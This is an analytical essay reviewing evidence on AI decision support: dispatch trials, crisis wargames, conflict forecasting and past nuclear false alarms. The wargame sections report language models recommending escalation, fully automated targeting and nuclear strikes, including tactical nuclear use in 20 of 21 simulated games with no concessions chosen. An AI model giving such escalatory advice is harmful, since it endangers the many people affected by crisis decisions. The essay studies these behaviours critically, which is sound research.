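The best evidence on professionals comes from emergency dispatch, where researchers can randomise real calls and later find out what was wrong with the patient. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that analysed calls in Copenhagen and estimated, every second, the chance that the patient's heart had stopped. Recognising a cardiac arrest quickly lets the dispatcher tell the caller sooner how to start chest compressions.

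When the estimate crossed a threshold, the trial randomly assigned whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had detected. The system displayed the alert in 318 of these and recorded but hid it in the other 336. The researchers also compared the software with the dispatchers on all 169,049 calls it processed.

| Who judged the call | Calls | Arrests recognised | Suspected arrests that were real |
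|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | All processed | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Dispatchers | All processed | 77.5% | 55.8% |
| Dispatchers, alert hidden | Arrests detected by the software | 90.5% | Not applicable |
| Dispatchers, alert shown | Arrests detected by the software | 93.1% | Not applicable |

The software detected cardiac arrests better than the dispatchers did, and about 20 seconds faster. Yet its alerts made no significant difference to how many arrests dispatchers recognised (p = 0.15), how quickly they did so (1.7 minutes on average in both groups), or how often they gave instructions for chest compressions.

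Blomberg and colleagues attribute this mainly to dispatchers not following the alerts, and in 22 calls dispatchers saw a correct alert but still failed to recognise the cardiac arrest. But the design left little room for improvement. Dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so even following every alert could have added only 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 10 points. A rough calculation from their counts puts the true effect between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 7, so the alert may have helped a little.

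The possible benefit was so small because the software and the dispatchers mostly recognised the same cases. The software also missed some of the calls in which dispatchers most needed help. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) summarises a later analysis of the software's errors, which found that missed cardiac arrests often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, language barriers or a caller who reported normal breathing. All of these could easily mislead a person as well.

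False alarms are the other part of the explanation. About 0.7% of calls involved a cardiac arrest. With a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, the earlier formula for rare events gives an 18% chance that an alert is right, which matches what the researchers found. A dispatcher who had learned from experience that more than four in five alerts were false had good reason to keep asking questions.

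Whether that was the right policy depends on how missed arrests are weighed against extra ambulance responses. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac-arrest response, an increase of 2.7% in emergency dispatches. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised. Many health services would probably accept this if they had ambulances to spare. A navy could accept that many unnecessary responses if each were a helicopter flight to look at a boat, but not if each were a shot fired.

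*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the Copenhagen software's alert also gave no reasons. A dispatcher could check it only by continuing the conversation, which would have happened anyway. This may be why recognition took the same time with and without the alert. An alert that quoted the caller's words, such as a description of gasping, might have prompted a better next question. In hindsight, the researchers thought they should have trained the dispatchers more, and they advised making the alerts more specific.

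The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups, so they could have learned from the alerts and improved on calls without them. The server was too small and missed a quarter of the calls, apparently at random. Neither weakness seems likely to have hidden a large effect.

Copenhagen's emergency service has since studied software that recognises strokes. On recordings of past calls, the software recognised 63.0% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for the call-takers, and 24.9% of its alarms were right, compared with 17.1% of theirs, according to *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*. This is more promising than the cardiac-arrest software, because it caught more cases with a smaller share of false alarms. But the cardiac-arrest software had also looked good on recordings, and in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition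 for medical helpline calls*, Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023), whose team included staff of the AI company Corti, did not test whether call-takers would act on the stroke software's alarms.

### Choosing which patient goes first

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that covered moments when at least two low-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In about half of cases, chosen at random, the software then marked the patient it rated most at risk, in red if its confidence was high and in orange if it was not. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, then sent the ambulance.

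The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, or to one tied for worst.

| Who chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the software | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the software | 68.3% |
| Software's choice every time (estimated) | 72.2% |

Dispatchers did better with the software than without it, and the median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance fell from 202 to 96 seconds. But the software alone would have done even better, which fits the average pattern in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

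Dispatchers followed the software 81% of the time. The 3.9-point loss came from the other 19%, which implies that when they overruled the software, they were right about 20 percentage points less often than it would have been. Some of those decisions may have been better than they look, since a nurse who has spoken to a patient can know things that vital signs don't show.

Dispatchers apparently did not use the colours to decide when to rely on the software. Its choice was correct 78.5% of the time when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was not, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%). A procedure might work better than a colour, for example one that requires a discussion only when the software's confidence is low. The researchers estimated that following the high-confidence recommendations and leaving the rest to dispatchers would have given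 71.8% correct choices, nearly as many as the software alone.

The main result was barely statistically significant, with an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). The researchers had to estimate some missing vital signs, and they acknowledge that changing only the random numbers used for this can change whether the result is significant. They also stopped before reaching their planned sample because one of them had to finish a doctoral thesis. Some dispatchers may have pressed the button again when the software showed them nothing, which would explain why the two groups were uneven. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

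If the difference between the two trials is real, the form of the help may explain it. The Copenhagen alerts interrupted dispatchers who were already working towards an answer, and most of the alerts were false. The Swedish dispatchers asked for advice when they had to choose somebody, and unaided they did only slightly better than chance, so they had more to gain and less reason to ignore the software. If this explanation is right, a tool that ranks contacts when the frigate's watch officer asks which to check next would be better than one that sounds an alarm for each suspicious boat. The officer would still need an alarm for boats that nobody has noticed.

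Lee and colleagues searched dispatch research from January 2021 to August 2026 and found only these two randomised trials, both of which tested older kinds of machine learning. Language models have so far been tested only on simulated calls and written scenarios. In one of these tests, GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics about which patient should get the ambulance 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous.

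## Crisis games and simulations

Researchers cannot create a real nuclear standoff to test software, so they use crisis games, or wargames. In these games, people play the leaders or advisers of a state, read a briefing, choose a response and learn what the other side did next. Unlike the emergency dispatch trials, a game about a blockade has no right answers, so whether players chose well is a matter of judgement. Researchers mostly measure behaviour, such as how long players hesitate, what they ask for and how far they escalate.

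### AI as an aid and AI in charge

Christopher Whyte's paper *Bolts from the blue* reports two large simulations with military and policy professionals. Some participants had no AI, some had AI as a decision-support tool, and some worked alongside an AI with authority to make decisions itself. According to the Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University, where Whyte teaches, participants who saw AI put in charge hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. Those who had it as a tactical aid behaved much as people do in a crisis without AI.

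Giving AI more authority changed how people behaved, which supports the view that the division of work matters, but this doesn't show which arrangement led to better decisions. A captain may be right to hesitate before letting a system open fire, but probably not to ask for a third intelligence report with two minutes left. The result for the tactical aid is just as hard to interpret. If people act much as they would have without it, the aid has not disrupted them, but it may not have helped them much either.

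Whyte attributes the hesitation to accumulating uncertainty about what the system can do, who is in command, and who is morally responsible. He therefore doubts that exposure to the technology alone will solve the problem. That seems right, because practice can teach an officer how often a classifier is wrong but can't settle who is responsible for the result.

In a related study by Whyte, the AI belonged to the attacker. Almost 700 emergency-management and security professionals from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia dealt with a foreign government interfering in an election. According to the VCU Wilder School, people who faced human hackers generally followed their training, whether or not the hackers had AI help. Those who were told that an AI was running the whole attack doubted their training, hesitated and asked for more intelligence. Experience and education moderated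 people's reactions to the AI-assisted attack, but not to the AI-run one.

A small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession did the opposite, taking risks and acting against their training. Whyte did not assign anyone that belief, so people who hold it may be bolder for other reasons. Still, a commander can't assume that an unfamiliar AI will make everyone on the staff more careful.

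### Uncertainty about the other side's AI

Leaders also have to guess how much the rival relies on AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two games from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple. The organisers randomly gave players an intelligence estimate that either described Purple's AI capabilities or left them unknown. The players had no AI adviser, so the games tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, not the value of decision support.

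The organisers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did. Purple first put pressure on Green's ally, then launched limited missile strikes, and finally carried out widespread conventional attacks that hit Green's early-warning radars and bomber bases.

In the opening round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure. The two groups did not differ significantly in the mix they chose or in its average severity. Later, they did not differ significantly in which part of Purple's military network they attacked or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the final round, players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose a significantly stronger conventional response. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", or striking hard now to prevent something worse.

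The lack of a difference in the early rounds is weaker evidence against the idea that AI is inherently escalatory than CSIS suggest. A game with 29 players can easily miss a moderate effect, and Purple had AI in both versions, so there was no AI-free crisis for comparison. The significant result is also shaky. The researchers made at least six comparisons, and if there were no real effects, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. Players in the same room also discussed the crisis together, so their choices were not fully independent.

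The explanation for the stronger response is still plausible. It is consistent with the Taiwan workshop described earlier, where experts struggled to interpret China's moves once they thought an AI might be making them. If one side can't tell whether the other will hesitate, it has a reason to attack the weapons that could strike back, and players who were uncertain about Purple's AI preferred to attack Purple's weapons. Rivals might therefore benefit from telling each other where people make the decisions, though neither can easily prove it.

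A government may also use the degree of human control over its systems as a threat. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. The game also suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attack on them would kill people and so be harder to overlook.

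The frigate's captain could announce that the ship's guns will fire automatically at anything within a mile. A coastguard crew that believes this will probably turn away. But if their boat has lost its steering, the captain has given up the chance to notice and hold fire. The arrangement that makes a threat most credible can therefore leave the least room to correct a mistake, and a frightened government will be most tempted by it at the worst moment. RAND's game was exploratory, so it shows that players can fall into this trap but not how often real governments would.

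### Language models compared with experts

Unlike a classifier that labels boats, a language model can recommend a whole strategy. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared recommendations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with those of 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. OpenAI has since superseded all three models.

The game was set in 2026, with an American carrier group facing a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advised the president over two moves, with 21 possible actions in total. The first move dealt with the crisis and rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia, and the team had to plan what to do next. The researchers asked each model to simulate whole six-person teams, for 80 games in each version of the set-up.

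The models agreed only partly with the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did (with no statistically significant difference), compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. These counts do not rank the models by quality, because a model can match the experts on sanctions and defence production and still differ on the one action that starts a war. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was also more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically.

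All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the new weapon for automated targeting, which could raise the risk. The experts' choices are only a reference point, because the designers built the game to have no best choice.

The models gave more aggressive advice when the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing. These priorities were, in order, to protect American service members, to limit damage to the carrier group and to avoid escalation. With them included, GPT-3.5 recommended firing more often, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to recommend holding fire. This is a defensible reading of orders that put American lives first, but a president who listed avoiding escalation as a safeguard might not expect it.

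The models were also poor at simulating disagreement. The team discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. These findings weigh against using models, at least those of that generation, to counter groupthink or to anticipate how an unusual adversary would react. The study did not test asking a model directly for objections to a plan, which is an easier task than acting out an argument among six people.

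The researchers told some human teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well trained its crew was. Neither difference had a detectable effect on the experts' choices, though a modest effect could have gone unnoticed with only 48 teams. The result is still a little worrying, since calibrated reliance means giving a weapon less freedom when it is less accurate.

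### A cautious adviser

A single game at George Mason University in December 2023 gave a different impression of GPT-4. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how a human team and GPT-4 each played the same American national security committee in a Taiwan Strait crisis, against a human team playing China. The human committee threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through the strait, while GPT-4 mostly proposed high-level talks and defensive steps.

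China backed down against the human team, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan. If this result were reliable, it would show that advice that avoids escalation at every step can eventually invite it. But the result comes from one pair of games, and China was played by Americans who could hear some of the human team's discussions. They may have been responding to their colleagues as much as to the moves in the game.

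The players' comments afterwards are more directly relevant to decision support. GPT-4 had proposed evacuation and humanitarian plans, a public communications strategy and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human team had considered. The players said they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them. But GPT-4 did not address some questions and mostly kept to its initial priorities, while the humans turned to longer-term aims as the crisis developed. It would have been sensible for the model to add options and for people to choose among them all, but the game did not test this arrangement.

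Advice also depends on which model a government buys. In 2025, the think tank that ran the Green and Purple games published its Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, which tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B gave significantly more escalatory recommendations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other two models were Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and newer models have superseded all seven. The models also tended to recommend less escalatory action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Each scenario involved a single choice, with no opponent to respond, so the benchmark is better for comparing models than for predicting how a crisis would unfold.

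### Nuclear use in 20 of 21 games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) did include an opponent. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers over 21 games. Newer models from the same companies have since superseded all three.

Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the other side's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. At the nuclear levels, a random accident could push an action up by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

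At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning strikes on military targets short of all-out nuclear war, in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
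| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two accidents) |

No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Threats rarely worked. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but that figure also covers alerts, tests and threats, and the rate after actual nuclear use was 18%.

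The main weakness of the 95% figure is that no human players went through the same games. Payne compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but real leaders have never played by these rules. The small number of games matters less. If the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%, and even 76% would be alarming. Accidents may explain a few of the cases, since 86% of games had at least one.

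GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games without a set deadline and every time in games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. An agency that tested the model only in games without a deadline would have judged it restrained. Payne suspects the cause is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to earn better ratings. He thinks this training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that strong pressure could overcome the reluctance. He notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

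The deadline may not have caused the difference, because the deadline scenarios also had more frightening briefings. One told each side that failing to strike first "means certain destruction", and another that defeat would end the nation's independence. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the briefings. The practical warning for a crisis staff is much the same, because a real emergency is likely to involve both time pressure and frightening information.

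### The model, its training text or the rules

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar results but did not get them. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a border crisis. The AI players, who set their own aims and wrote their moves freely, avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

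They conclude that the rules of a game, and above all the goals it sets, may cause escalation. Payne's rules partly support this. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The briefings warned that backing down would cost allies or invite new challenges, and no rule rewarded a peaceful settlement. The models did not receive the numbers behind the options, but they did receive the change in territory after each turn. A model that made concessions was therefore on course to lose, which makes the complete absence of concessions less surprising.

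The rules can't explain everything, because different models behaved differently under the same rules. In Payne's scenario about a test of alliances, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2, playing against itself for 40 turns, never went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. This suggests that the models themselves differ, perhaps because of how their developers trained them to behave. However, each pairing played that scenario only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

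A third explanation is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Their private doubts are seldom published. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on the Lamparth study, suspects the same cause. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said of her team's experiments with older models, as The Decoder reported.

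This explanation is plausible, but it does not easily explain League and Dawson's first two games, in which a model presumably trained on much the same literature found ways out of the crises. Lamparth and colleagues also cite research on early American attempts to replace human wargamers with computer programs, which led to more nuclear use even though those programs were not trained on strategists' writing. The usual explanation is that the programs lacked moral values and empathy, though their rules may have mattered too.

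League and Dawson are candid that they ran each of their three games only a few times and can't tell these causes apart. Their set-up differed from Payne's in two main ways, the goals and the format of the moves:

| | Moves chosen from a menu | Moves written freely |
|---|---|---|
| Game sets or strongly implies a goal | Payne: nuclear use in 95% of games | League and Dawson, last game: nuclear use |
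| Players set their own goals | Neither study | League and Dawson, first two games: no war |

The researchers propose an experiment that would fill in all four boxes using one scenario and one fixed version of one model, over a few hundred runs. If nuclear use is common only in the top row, the goal is the cause. If it is common only in the left column, the cause is the menu, perhaps because a list with many violent options makes them seem normal. If it is common in all four boxes, the cause is probably the model, its training text or the scenario. With about 100 runs in each box, the researchers could measure each rate to within roughly ten percentage points.

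That would take few resources and be well worth doing, but it would not separate the effect of the model from that of its training text, because each model has only one training history. To separate them, researchers would need to further train copies of one model, some on accounts of successful restraint and others on ordinary strategic writing, then play the same game with each. They would also need people to play by Payne's rules. If experienced officials also used nuclear weapons in most games, the high rate would be weak evidence about AI in particular.

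Even if the rules are the cause, the finding would still be somewhat worrying. Governments in a dispute usually want to win it, and their staff are quite likely to ask the software how. A model that finds ways out of a crisis when it isn't told to win, but turns to nuclear weapons when it is, is safe only if the request is worded carefully. The effect of the president's priorities on GPT-3.5 supports this concern. Staff could reduce the risk somewhat by asking separately for the best way to win and the best way to end the crisis, then comparing the answers.

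### From a model's move to a leader's decision

In Payne's games, the model's choice took effect without human review. A leader who received the same advice might immediately dismiss a nuclear option, in which case the 95% figure would not matter in practice. The leader might also reject it but settle on a conventional strike that looks moderate by comparison, or might accept it late in a long crisis. Games between models can't show which of these responses is likely.

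Panda and Reddie therefore call it a "category error" to treat such games as wargames, which exist to study human judgement. They would rather use language models to write scenarios, critique human teams and analyse the notes afterwards. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that abstract contests between models reveal little about real escalation, and favours concrete scenarios that draw on doctrine, history and games with people. League and Dawson reply that people and AI may soon make these decisions together, so the AI's tendencies are worth studying too. The two positions are compatible, because knowing that a model tends to escalate is useful to whoever buys it or writes its instructions, even if it doesn't predict what a president would do.

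League and Dawson noticed that in a set of Napoleonic games, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be reproducing the historical record instead of responding to the situation. A model that did this while advising on a new kind of crisis could confidently give advice that fits a past crisis better than the current one. Running it many times would not expose the mistake, because every run would repeat it.

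The response to AI advice also depends on who receives it. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, argues that flexible leaders who think in probabilities would trust, question or override the same advice differently from leaders bound to one doctrine. The argument is theoretical, but it fits Whyte's finding that professionals with different beliefs about AI reacted in opposite ways.

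Games with human players have the same low stakes as laboratory experiments, and they also distort behaviour. League and Dawson say that games bias players strongly towards action, and Panda and Reddie say that players, like governments, seem to overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. The amount of escalation in a game is therefore a poor forecast of the amount in a real crisis. Comparing randomly assigned groups in the same game is more reliable because both groups share the distortion, though real fear could still change how people respond to advice.

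A more useful crisis game would give an AI adviser to only some of the human teams and vary what the adviser does. One group could receive a single recommendation from a model told to win, another could receive a list of ways to end the crisis, and a third could write its own plan before asking the model for objections. Researchers could count how often each group escalated, how many options it considered and how often it rejected deliberately bad advice. Whyte's simulations come closest to this design, but they varied the AI's level of authority rather than the content of its advice.

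## The record of early-warning systems

Researchers can score a warning more easily than the advice in a crisis game, because the predicted war, missile attack or flood either happens or doesn't. They have done this most openly for armed conflict, where they compare forecasting models with very simple rules.

### Turning past violence into a forecast

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, or VIEWS. Each month, according to PRIO's *VIEWS*, the system predicts how many people will die in conflicts involving a state, from one to 36 months ahead. It produces one forecast for countries and another for squares of land about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East. Outsiders can check most of this work, because VIEWS's *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) commits the project to public data and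 to publishing evaluations of its performance.

VIEWS also runs prediction challenges, in which other teams forecast the same deaths from the same data. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) explains how one entry works. Its data cover 13,110 squares every month since 1990 and include past deaths, population, climate, natural resources and some economic information. The model learns from pairs, each of which matches the data on a square in one month with the number of deaths there some months later. A forecast 14 months ahead needs its own model, trained on pairs that span 14 months.

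Each forecast has two stages. The first estimates the chance that violence will kill anyone in the square that month. The second, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if there were such violence. The software then lists 1,000 possible outcomes. If the first stage gives a 5% chance of deadly violence, 50 of the outcomes are death tolls from the second stage and the other 950 are zeros.

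A forecast that lists possible death tolls with their probabilities is more useful than a single number. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) compares a 1% chance of 120 deaths with a 60% chance of one death. The averages are both close to one death (1.2 and 0.6), but an aid agency would prepare for the two risks very differently.

### How much the models add

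The challenge's baselines need no machine learning. One always predicts zero deaths. Another assumes that the latest month's violence will continue, with a little random variation. A third, which the organisers call "conflictology", takes a place's death tolls from the past 12 months and treats each as equally likely in every coming month. A variant for the small squares also uses the tolls from neighbouring squares.

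The main score measures how far the forecast's spread of possible outcomes was from what happened, so lower is better. When the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error, so the all-zero forecast's score is the average number of deaths.

| Forecast | Countries, average score 2018–2023 | Squares, average score 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 56.84 | 0.449 |
| Latest month continues | 158.16 | 2.145 |
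| Past 12 months | 49.36 | 0.506 |
| Past 12 months, with neighbours | Not applicable | 0.448 |
| Machine-learning model for squares | Not applicable | 0.436 |

The machine-learning model in the last row, from Mittermaier and colleagues, beats the best baseline by just under 3%. Its lead was about 10% in 2018, but less than 0.4% in both 2021 and 2022, when deaths in Ethiopia soared. A few enormous death tolls dominate the scores for those two years, so those scores are a poor guide to the model's skill elsewhere. But events this deadly are the ones a government would most want to know about in advance.

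A small gap in these scores can matter because nearly all squares are peaceful nearly all the time, and any forecast gets those right. Mittermaier and colleagues tested this with simulated data. Moving 10% of the forecasts of violence to the wrong squares worsened the score by 0.018 in conditions like those of 2018 and by 0.027 in conditions like those of 2023. By that measure, the model's lead was equivalent to about eight percentage points of accuracy in 2018 and three in 2023, which is a real but modest improvement for so much added complexity.

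The scoring also penalises a model for giving peaceful countries even a small chance of violence. Of 80 countries, 32 had no deaths from state conflict in any of the six test years, so a forecast of zero deaths was perfect there. The machine-learning model always assigns some probability to violence, so it scored worse than the all-zero forecast in all 32. It ranked fifth of six methods on the main score averaged over all countries, but first when the average included only countries that had violence in a given year.

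A fairer test uses forecasts that teams submit before the events. The challenge collected predictions for July 2024 to June 2025, and in February 2025 PRIO reported that the conflictology baseline was leading at both the country and the local level. Mittermaier and colleagues say their models eventually came first among the entries for small squares, but that ranking against other teams doesn't establish that they overtook the baseline.

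Newer models may do better. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports substantially higher accuracy than VIEWS's official forecasts at one to twelve months, especially for small squares. Its model uses attention, a technique from language models, to weigh recent months against each other. But researchers who build a model after the events can adjust it until it matches what happened, which is impossible with a live forecast. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares another new model with VIEWS's live forecasts over six-month periods, and suggests that its method probably can't predict reliably as far as twelve months ahead.

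### Why new wars are harder to predict

Teams in an earlier VIEWS competition had to forecast changes in the number of deaths. The project's report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, calls this one of the hardest problems in early warning. A rule that always predicted no change beat most of the models on common measures. Hegre and colleagues explain that even sophisticated models tend to miss outbreaks of fighting in peaceful places.

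The best predictor of violence is earlier violence, as *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) notes. During a continuing war, a model has plenty of recent violence to work from. Before a new war, the record shows little, so the model has to rely on conditions such as poverty or weak government, which change slowly. These conditions can mark a country as dangerous for twenty years without indicating the month in which fighting will start. As a result, current systems are much better at predicting where violence will occur than when.

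Outbreaks are also rare, so models have few examples to learn from. Fewer than 0.4% of the monthly records in Mittermaier and colleagues' training data contain any deaths. Most of those records come from news reports, which cover some places far better than others. A war may ultimately start because of a decision by a handful of people, which no public dataset contains. In one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99% of the possible outcomes from Mittermaier and colleagues' model were zero deaths in a period when many people died.

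In its VIEWS forecast for 2026, PRIO listed Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria as having the highest expected battle deaths. All of them already had armed conflicts, so the list would have surprised few diplomats. The predicted death counts are still useful for planning aid, and the forecasts for small grid squares can help planners direct it to particular districts.

This kind of forecast is much less useful in an international standoff. The challenge entries used data that ended two months before the forecast period began, whereas the captain of the frigate in the earlier example has sixteen minutes. VIEWS also counts deaths, so a confrontation in a strait that nearly started a war but killed nobody would be recorded as a zero. A model trained on those counts has little chance to learn to recognize near misses.

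### Bots against professional forecasters

Language models can use information that VIEWS leaves out, such as a minister's speech or this morning's news. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI forecasting programs ("bots") with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

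Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Using more bots did not help either, since a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reached a similar conclusion about another contest. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

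These results make bots a serious option for political forecasting. A bot can update hundreds of forecasts every hour, more than any team of professionals could. A crisis staff could use one to estimate how likely a rival is to attack before looking at any alarm, because how much to trust an alarm depends heavily on that estimate.

Forecasting contests are weaker evidence about rare crises. Suppose a contest includes 100 unrelated questions about disasters, each with a true probability of 1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens. In that case, a forecaster who put every risk at 0.1% will score better than one who correctly said 1%, despite underestimating the danger tenfold. Skill can be measured much faster on ordinary questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. That skill probably carries over to rare crises to some extent, but a contest of this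 size can't show how far.

The people who write contest questions have also already noticed that an event might happen, defined it and set a date. In a real surprise attack, much of the failure may be that nobody asked whether it could happen. Bots could help by generating and monitoring thousands of questions about unlikely events, although people would then need a way to decide which alerts deserved attention.

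### The nuclear false alarms

Nuclear attack is the extreme case of a rare event. Warning centres have had to judge many alarms, but none has come from a real attack. The best-known false alarms differ in where the error arose and in what evidence contradicted the alarm.

| Date | What the machine showed | Source of the error | Evidence against an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | An exercise or test scenario in the live system | Radar sites saw no missiles |
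| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles, up to 2,020 | A faulty chip in communications equipment | Satellites and radars saw no launches, and the screens disagreed |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflecting off clouds | The attack was implausibly small, and ground radar did not confirm it |

In November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles on their way (UPI, 2019). Bomber and missile forces went on alert, and an emergency command aircraft took off (Kimball, 2019). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* instead mentions routine testing of an overworked computer. Staff were sceptical from the start because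 relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and calls to the radar sites supported their doubts.

During the alarm of 3 June 1980, warning screens showed inconsistent numbers of missiles. At 2:25 in the morning, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD, which received data from all the sensors, reported no launches. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A Pentagon screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed.

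By then, according to a report to the Senate by Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart, all the command posts were convinced that the data were wrong. The Pentagon's duty officer still moved the discussion up to a more senior conference, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, after NORAD had put its computers back into the same configuration to reproduce the fault, false missiles appeared and bomber crews started their engines again. A chip worth less than a dollar had caused the fault by corrupting routine test messages, in which the field for the number of missiles should have shown zero.

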